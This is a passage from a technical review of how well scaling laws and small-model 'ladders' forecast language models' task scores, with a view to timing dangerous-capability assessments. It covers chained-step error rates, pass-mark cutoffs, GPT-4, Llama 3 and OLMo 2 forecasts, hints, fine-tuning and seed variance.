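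When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, lengthening the chain moves the success curve to the right without making it steeper or changing its shape. If the number of steps doubles, the model needs half the error rate per step to achieve the same success rate, which takes 4x the compute in the halving scenario. Whatever the length of the task, a 4x increase in compute can't add more than about 25 percentage points to the success rate.

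This gives a rough way to design a buffer. If the error rate halves with each 4x increase in training compute, practice tasks half as long as a real attack give a buffer of about 4x at any given success rate. A 6x buffer requires practice tasks about 40% as long as the attack. If the error rate falls by only 19% with each 4x increase, practice tasks half as long give a buffer of roughly 90x. The same tests could therefore leave a large or a very small buffer, depending on how fast the error rate falls, which the loss curve doesn't show.

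### Pass marks

A cutoff can also make steady progress look like a jump, even when the task doesn't involve a chain of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the general case, in which an underlying score improves gradually but an observer sees only whether it has passed the cutoff.

Suppose the average quality of a model's programs rises from 40 to 80, gaining 10 points with every 4x increase in compute, and a program works only if it scores at least 70. If individual programs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The jump is sharper if the programs vary less. With a standard deviation of 5, the success rate is still only 2% when the average reaches 60, but it is 50% at the next step and 98% at the one after.

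Pass marks in the tests themselves can sharpen the curve further. The once-in-ten rule in Anthropic's 2023 autonomy tests is an example. Applied to the 100-step task in the halving scenario, with independent tries, it gives these results:

| Compute | Success in one try | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.6% | 6% |
| 4x | 8% | 56% |
| 16x | 28% | 96% |

The first 4x step raises the success rate by about seven percentage points and the chance of a pass by about fifty. With five tasks of this kind, the chance of passing the required half rises from 0.2% to 62%, and then to almost 100%. An assessment just after the first step would probably trigger the alarm, even though one just before it would find almost nothing.

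This is mostly an advantage for a warning test, because the test triggers while the model still fails most of its attempts. Suppose a real attack takes 250 steps. At 4x, when the test is more likely than not to trigger, the model would complete the attack in about 0.2% of attempts. If the test triggers only at 16x, the model would complete it in 4% of attempts. An attacker may get repeated tries too, and ten tries at 4% give about a one-in-three chance of success.

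### What a developer can measure early

Whether anyone can forecast these curves depends on what the testers record. The first model in the halving scenario has an error rate of 5% per step. If it attempts the 100-step task ten times and the testers record only complete successes, there is a 94% chance that they will record none. The next model, with a true success rate of 8%, will most likely succeed once or not at all. Nobody could predict the third model's 28% success rate from results like these.

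The testers learn much more from the same ten attempts if they record where each one first went wrong. On average the model gets about 20 steps into the task, so the testers see about 200 steps and ten errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly a third. With a few more attempts, and the same test on the next model, they would see the rate fall from about 5% to about 2.5%. Assuming the trend continues, the developer can predict an error rate of 1.25% for the model after that, and so a success rate of about 28%.

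A developer could get the same information from complete successes, but it would need far more attempts. Testers would have to run the task about 1,700 times to see ten successes from the first model. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed up to about $1,000 of computing per attempt, so a single task could cost up to about $1.7 million. For benchmarks, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo similarly recommended using a continuous metric or collecting enough data to measure very low success rates.

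Counting errors by step is harder for realistic tasks than for arithmetic, because an intruder can take several routes into a network and testers may disagree about which mistakes were fatal. Anthropic's plan included having a person read the transcripts and summarise why the model failed, which could provide some of the data. Testers also learn very little about the final steps, which may be the hardest, because a model with a 5% error rate per step gets through the first 80 steps without an error less than 2% of the time. They can start some attempts partway through, with the earlier steps already done, but then they have to assume that this doesn't change how difficult the remaining steps are.

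### Whether errors are constant and independent

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied the chain formula to the digits of a sum. They said in a footnote that the formula's independence assumption is not true, but the resulting curves still resembled the published ones. The assumption matters more for long tasks, where a model has time to compound its mistakes or correct them.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a simple model to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The model gives each AI agent a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, rather than per step, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. It fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with fewer parameters. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about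 a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered within the margin of error. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found ratios between a quarter and a sixth across AI models, so success fell off faster on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. The parameter that describes the change was about 0.6 for AI agents, where 1 would mean a constant rate. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate gives it a 0.1% chance of success on ten-hour tasks, while Hamilton's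 curve gives it about 6%. A developer who assumed a constant rate could therefore badly underestimate an agent's success on the longest tasks.

The falling rate could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than from agents becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% per step on half of its 100-step tasks and 9% on the other half. The average is 5%, but overall success is about 18%, nearly all of it on the easy tasks, instead of the 0.6% it would be if every task had a 5% error rate per step. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like Hamilton's is compatible with a failure rate that stays constant or rises within every task.

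Repeated attempts at one task also tend to have the same outcome. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The once-in-ten rule is therefore less sensitive than the table above suggests, because ten tries at a hard task may reveal little more than one would.

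Zhao also tested directly whether a step stays equally hard when the task gets longer. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times at each of two lengths. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When those same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. It did much worse on the second half than on the first. The share of fully correct 48-step runs was about 50 percentage points below what two equally hard halves would give. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect in this model and about half of it in a second one.

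Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found another reason why errors accumulate. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step. With a constant 1% error rate, a model would stay above 50% success for 68 steps, but even the best model tested without reasoning first fell below 50% within 15. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering were not.

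These results make forecasts from short tasks unreliable in both directions. If a model makes errors more often as a task gets longer, a developer who measures its error rate on short tasks will overestimate the danger from long ones. Overestimating is the safer mistake, but if a new model no longer loses accuracy over long tasks, its success on them can rise much faster than its error rate on short tasks suggests. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it answered directly, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100.

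Recovery from errors has a similar effect. METR compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. But agents still miss many chances to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first serious error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice an error and go on to succeed.

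*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

Gains from compute can be sharper if models also get better at repairing their errors. In the 100-step task, the error rate halves with each 4x increase in compute. If the model repairs none of its errors at first, half after one increase and three quarters after two, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 5% to 1.25% and then 0.3%, and success rises from 0.6% to 28% and then 73%. Without repairs, success reaches only 28% after two increases. Measuring errors on isolated steps would therefore miss most of the rise to 73%. Testers could measure recovery by planting mistakes partway through a task,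 as Sinha and colleagues did, and counting how often each new model finds and fixes them.

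## Forecasting task scores from smaller models

To test whether task scores are predictable, researchers train a series of small models (a "ladder") with one recipe, fit a curve to their scores, extend the curve to a much larger model trained in the same way, and compare the forecast with that model's actual score. The difficulty depends largely on the extrapolation ratio, which is the larger model's training compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit. A developer that runs an assessment at every 4x increase in compute needs forecasts that hold at a ratio of only 4. Most published experiments use much higher ratios, but on easier tasks than a cyberattack.

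### GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind in 2023. It predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the formula with an irreducible term to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results. The forecast was very accurate when OpenAI tested it on its own code that was not in the training data.

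OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. The company took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over the problems, and fitted

−(average log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%. The models in the fit had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before training finished. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It reported that four of the other five groups went almost as well, while GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest.

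OpenAI left out the hardest problems because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. The fit included only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI supposed that the same law holds for the rest but couldn't check. For dangerous capabilities, the omitted problems matter most, since a developer wants to forecast skills that its current models don't have.

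The GPT-4 Technical Report gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would therefore have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Two steps from compute to accuracy

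Many later forecasts use an intermediate quantity called task loss, which is like pretraining loss but measured only on the correct answers to the test questions. Task loss can fall while a model is still choosing wrong answers, so even weak models provide usable data.

Researchers first measure the task loss of each small model and fit a curve that relates it to compute, or to model size and the amount of training text. They then fit an S-shaped curve that relates task loss to accuracy. Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs as the loss falls, and levels off near the top. To forecast a larger model's accuracy, they put its planned size and data into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second. This method comes closest yet to what a developer planning its assessments would want, which is a way to predict a score from an amount of compute before training the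 model.

Meta used the method to forecast how its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the ladder ran from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations, and the target model used 3.8 × 10^25, which is 3,800 times the top of the ladder. The forecast was only slightly too low, but Meta showed the result for just this one benchmark. The ratio of 3,800 also applies only to the first step. For the second, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the ladder models, so the accuracy curve didn't have to be extrapolated as far.

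*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports prediction errors for a set of tasks. The predictions were for two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They were based on a "ladder" of 16 smaller models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size was trained on the amount of text Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend, and on two, five and ten times as much. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two OLMo 2 models. Its largest run used about 2 × 10^21 operations, so the smaller OLMo 2 model took about 80 times as much compute as that run, and the larger about 200 times.

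Their curves for MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, show how the method works:

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L the task loss, in bits per byte of answer text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives a loss of about 0.75, and the second converts that loss to an accuracy of about 51%. The model actually scored about 49%, and Bhagia and colleagues' forecast, which used unrounded constants, was within 0.6 percentage points of that. The forecast is sensitive to rounding in the exponents. For example, changing 0.23 to 0.225 moves it by two points.

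The table gives the size of the error on each task, in percentage points.

| Task | Content | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
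| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts for half the tasks are good enough for almost any planning purpose. The two ARC forecasts are about ten points too low, because the first step overestimated the loss. For a dangerous capability, such an underestimate would falsely reassure the developer. Meta forecast ARC Challenge well at a much larger ratio, so an accurate forecast for one family of models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on the same task for another.

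A developer may be able to tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the error of the second step and how much a small model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten saved copies. Error also grew with the gap in compute between the ladder and the target. When they cut the ladder's total compute from 3.2% of the smaller target's to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. With the full ladder, they could still forecast three of the less noisy tasks to within three points for a 32-billion-parameter model, at a ratio of nearly 600, but errors were higher overall.

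The first formula takes model size and data separately because a small model trained on more text can use the same total compute as a larger one trained on less. When the forecasts used compute alone, the error in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3%, although the ARC forecasts improved. An assessment rule based only on training compute would treat a small model and a larger one the same if their totals matched.

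### Forecasts over a single interval

The closest match to a developer's schedule comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They worked at Apple and trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the intermediate loss and related accuracy directly to compute:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

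For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as many, slightly more than Google's 6x interval. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The errors on the two programming benchmarks were under 2 points.

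Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting scores in one step is better because errors in the first of two steps carry over into the second. Bhagia and colleagues' one-step predictions had average errors of more than 30 points, but they used a more complicated formula that is harder to fit. So the choice of formula can matter as much as the number of steps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

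These results are encouraging for spacing assessments by compute. With one recipe and a ratio of about 6, average scores on familiar benchmarks are fairly predictable. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so their forecasts, like those for GPT-4, start after the models have begun to succeed.

### Answers the model has to write

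Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, whereas hazardous tasks usually require a model to produce something. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied written solutions to mathematics problems by the open Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set from competitions. The models attempted each problem many times, so the researchers could estimate the chance of at least one success in one, a hundred or ten thousand tries.

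They then hid the results of the models trained with more compute, fitted a curve to the rest, and forecast the results of the model trained with the most, about 2.2 × 10^22 operations. On GSM8K, the forecasts became useful once the fit included a model within about 100x of the target's compute, or about 30x for ten thousand tries. For a single try, the error settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate were 5%, for example, the forecast would typically be around 3.7% or 6.7%. That is accurate enough to be useful over a 4x interval. However, the study covers only one family of models, and it used partly trained copies instead of separate finished runs.

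The same curves are unreliable for forecasting the distant future. Like the loss formula, each includes an irreducible error, which limits the score it can predict. For the same models making a single try at the same GSM8K problems, the formula based on compute implies a ceiling of about 14%, and the one based on model size and data implies about 2%. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, with some of the benchmark's training questions in its pretraining data, so ceilings like these are weak evidence of what other recipes can reach.

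Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting pass rates from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. The forecasts were no more accurate overall, but the fitted relationship was stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute on GSM8K, and over only about two on MATH. This probability could still be a useful early measurement for tasks on which small models rarely succeed.

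### Tasks that small models fail

Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU scores well, but even this success depended on the format of the test. They treated the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. In the ordinary exam format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to name a letter. Small models score no better than chance in this format, so Bhagia and colleagues had no trend to fit across the ladder.

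As the two target models trained, their accuracy in this format stayed at chance, rose rapidly, and then grew slowly. The rise came at around 70,000 training steps in the smaller model and 20,000 in the larger. Both points correspond to between 1.2 and 1.4 × 10^22 operations, about six or seven times the compute of the largest ladder model. A developer watching only the ladder models' exam scores would have seen chance accuracy, even though the rise was less than two 4x compute intervals away.

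The jump also came at the same time on every task, from social situations to school science. The models had probably learned to answer with letters, a single skill that affected all the scores. This is the shared-factor pattern that Barnett and Thiergart worried about. In this case, results from the other test format showed that the underlying knowledge had been growing gradually, so better elicitation would have removed most of the surprise.

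Bhagia and colleagues could forecast final exam-format scores on MMLU to within half a point, but only by using copies of each target model saved partway through training. They needed data from the first half of the smaller model's run and the first quarter of the larger one's, so the forecasts extrapolated by factors of about 2 and 4.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. In the Delphi family of open models, GSM8K scores stay near the floor for models trained with up to 10^22 operations, but the model trained with 10^23 gets 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to all the smaller models forecast about 14%, a serious underestimate for an extrapolation of only ten times the compute.

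Van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the test easier by a controlled amount, so that small models succeed some of the time. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. They then fit all the results with one S-shaped curve in which accuracy depends on a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of compute, so raising the hint level has a similar effect to adding compute. Setting the hint level to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

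With help from a stronger model, a curve fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations came within three points of the score of the 10^23 model, which used 1,000 times that compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is a large improvement on the kind of task where ordinary forecasts fail, but the method needs worked solutions, and the best Delphi result also needed the stronger model.

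### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Fine-tuning can also reveal an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested saved copies of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models. With a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at or barely above chance on four benchmarks. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on similar questions, weaker models began to succeed, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker ones did.

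They fitted a curve to this movement and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast of the pretraining loss at which models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. The forecasts worked over these ratios of compute:

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3x |
| GSM8K | 3.9x |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3x |
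| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x |

So on two of the four benchmarks, the method gives much less notice than a 4x interval requires. Snell and colleagues also set a generous standard for success, accepting any forecast within 0.1 of the true point on the loss scale. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a gap of 0.1 in models like these corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in compute or more. Many of the actual errors were much smaller, but a forecast could meet this standard and still be wrong by a whole assessment interval.

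Snell and colleagues also estimated how large a Llama 2 model would have to be to start succeeding on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The existing Llama 2 models solve almost none of its problems. Using fine-tuned versions of them, they put the size at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model that Meta released has 70 billion parameters.

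The compute at which an ability appears therefore depends on how hard the testers try to bring it out. A team that only prompts its models will first see the ability at a higher level of compute than a team that fine-tunes them. This supports Anthropic's early decision to count abilities that cheap extra training could bring out. Fine-tuning could also serve as a practical warning test, because once a fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a task, a somewhat larger model may soon manage it with only a prompt.

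### Runs that differ only by chance

A model's score depends partly on chance, but a single curve through a ladder accounts only for recipe and compute. Developers start from random parameter values and shuffle the training data, and a number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test examples used 40-digit numbers.

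At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that almost always failed. The share that succeeded rose fairly steadily with network size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump, and its position would have depended on luck. The two groups were still visible when the researchers replaced exact-match scores with a continuous measure of error.

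Pretraining a large language model 80 times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with random values, then retrained the model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. Most of the 80 runs scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, and all of them reached roughly the level of guessing or better when the share was above 20%. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version did consistently well.

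Pretraining loss across the 80 runs formed one smooth cluster, so a developer could not have told from the loss that the runs had split on the task. The experiment has limits, since the failing models had mostly not relearned how to give a valid multiple-choice answer, and nobody retrained them from the beginning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar behaviour in complete pretraining runs, using ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random times in training, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to use for the task.

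Random variation between training runs makes a ladder of smaller models less informative near a jump in scores. If 30% of runs at some size acquire a skill, three separate runs will all miss it about a third of the time. A model that fails a warning test may also have been an unlucky run, in which case a new run with the same recipe and no extra compute could pass. The problem is smaller when a developer tests one model repeatedly during a single run, because the starting values stay the same. The evidence for this variation also comes from small models, and larger ones seem to acquire a given skill more reliably. But a frontier developer is most interested in skills at the edge of what its models can learn, which some runs acquire and others miss.

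### The same loss on different data

A developer that measures effective compute by loss also assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat this as a working rule, but only for models with the same pretraining data. They checked it on a few easy tasks with two versions of the transformer, and the results for both fell on the same line.

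The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models by plotting their loss on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the size of the model or the training settings hardly moved the curve, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, had little effect. Changing the training text moved it substantially, and just removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy, so their finding does not rule out the seed effects described by Zhao and colleagues.

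The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same outside collection of text and found that the second version began to succeed on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first. Comparing the two by loss alone would therefore have underestimated the second.

Developers often change their training data between model generations, and can also remove hazardous material. If a new mixture contains much more material on computer security, a model's loss on general text may indicate 2x the effective compute of the last model, even though its ability to carry out cyberattacks has improved by much more than a 2x increase would predict. The mixture can also change within a training run. Meta found that finishing the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a small amount of data that included GSM8K's training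 questions raised its score on that benchmark by 24%, but the same step made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

Holding the data fixed doesn't make long forecasts reliable either. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss curve several times, using separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The curves agreed near the fitted data but diverged further from it. The researchers also had to tune carefully to find a law at all in models this small. They couldn't fit one reliably with 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to fit one accurately. Their results favour forecasting in short steps, as in a compute-indexed schedule, over a single forecast across several orders of magnitude.

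### Hazardous tasks on a ladder

None of these experiments included a hazardous task or tested models as agents working through a long task with tools. The closest task was programming, and each HumanEval problem requires only a single function. A developer can't assume that a forecast error of two points on school science or short programs would be as small for breaking into a network, where a model has to combine many skills and recover from mistakes.

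The design is also harder to apply to such tasks, partly because small models would fail almost all of them. Agents also depend heavily on post-training, whereas most ladders consist of models that have only been pretrained, and post-training every model on the ladder would add to the cost. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less when an agent has to combine several skills.

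Hints may help get around the first problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention dangerous capabilities as one reason to forecast task scores, and suggest trying hints on long agentic tasks, but they tested only mathematics and difficult exam questions. For cybersecurity, a developer could start models partway through an intrusion, fit a curve relating their success to compute and the number of steps completed in advance, and use it to forecast unaided success at the next assessment. Since the developer would test the next model anyway, it could check each forecast within one interval and gradually build the record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing in 2024.

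## How often published task scores follow a scaling law

Researchers choose the tasks for a ladder experiment and often leave out those on which small models do no better than chance. A successful experiment therefore shows that they could forecast one set of scores, but not how common predictable scores are. Re-analyses of existing results give a better idea of how often task scores follow a simple curve and why many don't.

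### Eighteen tasks out of 46

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that a simple scaling law closely fit the scores on only 39% of 46 tasks. All the tasks come from one earlier project, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, for which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. The tasks include reading comprehension, common-sense questions and parts of BIG-Bench.

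Gadre and colleagues had proposed this relationship between a model's loss and its error rate on a task:

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss on held-out text, and ε, k and γ are positive constants fitted to the data. As the loss falls, e^(−γL) grows and the error shrinks. A plot of the score against e^(−γL) is a straight line, which is why Lourie and colleagues call this a linear scaling law. They sorted the 46 tasks into six groups:

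| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | It stays close to the straight line |
| Breakthrough | It rises along an S-shaped curve |
| Noisy | It improves, but with wide scatter |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |

Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another team sorting the same plots might reach a different total. The tasks also aren't a random sample. Even if they were, a count of 18 out of 46 would be compatible with a true share of about 26% to 54%.

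Some of the irregular tasks may have been too hard for such small models. Gadre and colleagues found only 17 tasks on which any model with 154 million parameters scored at least ten points above chance. If every model is close to guessing, the scores will appear to have no trend, whatever happens at larger scale. Difficulty can't explain every case, because CommonsenseQA was one of the 17 and its score still changed direction.

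### Small changes that reverse a trend

To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same held-out text. Lourie and colleagues tried two kinds of held-out text, English web pages from the C4 collection and code in 100 programming languages. They then asked which models did better on a task at the same loss, those trained on C4 or those trained on another collection, RedPajama.

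| Task | Loss measured on web pages | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | No difference | C4 models do much better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | RedPajama models do better | C4 models do better |

This is probably because C4 contains very little code. A model trained on C4 has a high loss on code even if it is good at English, so one that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is probably better at English.

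So if a developer changes its training data between models, an estimate of effective compute based on loss also depends on the held-out text. Anthropic's 2024 plan to measure progress on data related to its thresholds should help, but using relevant text doesn't fully solve the problem. The two kinds of model still differed on CoQA, an English task, when the researchers measured loss on English.

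Forecasts of the loss itself can also fail on text that is rare in the training data. When Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of models trained on C4, their errors were often large for code but stayed within 7.6% for German. A developer that removes hazardous material from its training data may therefore find it harder to predict the loss on that material.

Lourie and colleagues also compared these results with 200 saved copies of models from another project, DataDecide. The projects had ten tasks in common but used different network designs, prompts and question formats. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in Gadre's results, which used a version with fewer answer options, and followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with a different shape and amount of scatter. Lourie and colleagues excluded Social IQa from their analysis because one version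 of the testing software had wrong answers in its key.

Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in DataDecide's, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer that tests at every 4x increase in compute could easily have the same problem. At Chinchilla's scale, a 4x increase lowers the loss by only about 0.04, so noise could hide a real trend across two or three successive models.

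### What a poor fit leaves open

The 39% is the share of tasks that closely fit one formula, and a task that doesn't fit it may still be predictable with another. The breakthrough tasks fit an S-shaped curve better, and Bhagia and colleagues used such a curve to forecast scores on half of their tasks to within about two points. But an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part. An inverse trend can also be predictable while it lasts.

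The figure also describes how well a curve fits existing results over a very wide range of compute. Gadre's models span more than nine 4x steps. A score whose trend changed once in that range would fail the test, even if forecasts over most single steps would have been accurate. A close fit also doesn't guarantee that the curve will hold for models larger than those in the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues later restated the result as 39% of tasks scaling "reliably", which goes a little further than the original study, which didn't test forecasts.

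Krajewski and colleagues made accurate short-range forecasts, which is compatible with the low count because they used one training recipe and only models that already scored above chance. In a similar summary of the field, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) states that task scores are much noisier than loss but often follow simple power laws when researchers control the training.

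### How wrong answers affect a score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, traces the loss of predictability in multiple-choice tests to a particular step in the scoring. Testers calculate the score as follows:

1. They take the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its text.
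2. They convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. They divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers, to get the right answer's share.
4. They mark the question correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The researchers followed individual questions through these steps, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the harder school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the log-likelihood step. The second step did not change the ranking of models. After the third step, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

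The third step is the one that makes scores track compute less closely, because it brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and the probability of the right answer doubles with every 4x increase in compute. The four options' probabilities don't add up to 100% because the model could also write something that isn't on the list.

| Compute | Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Right answer's share | Result |
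|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 40% | Correct |
| 4x | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% | Wrong |
| 16x | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 40% | Correct |

The log-likelihood rises by the same amount each time, so a developer could forecast it perfectly. But the share doesn't change, and the middle model gets the question wrong because it now gives the highest probability to answer B, which may be a common misconception. If two percentage points moved from B to C, the middle model would be correct again, even though the probability of the right answer and the total for the wrong ones would stay the same.

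A score with partial credit doesn't solve this. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's shares and a perfect answer, so lower is better. The three models score 0.50, 0.62 and 0.50, so the largest does no better than the smallest. In the study, too, using the Brier score did not restore the correlation with compute.

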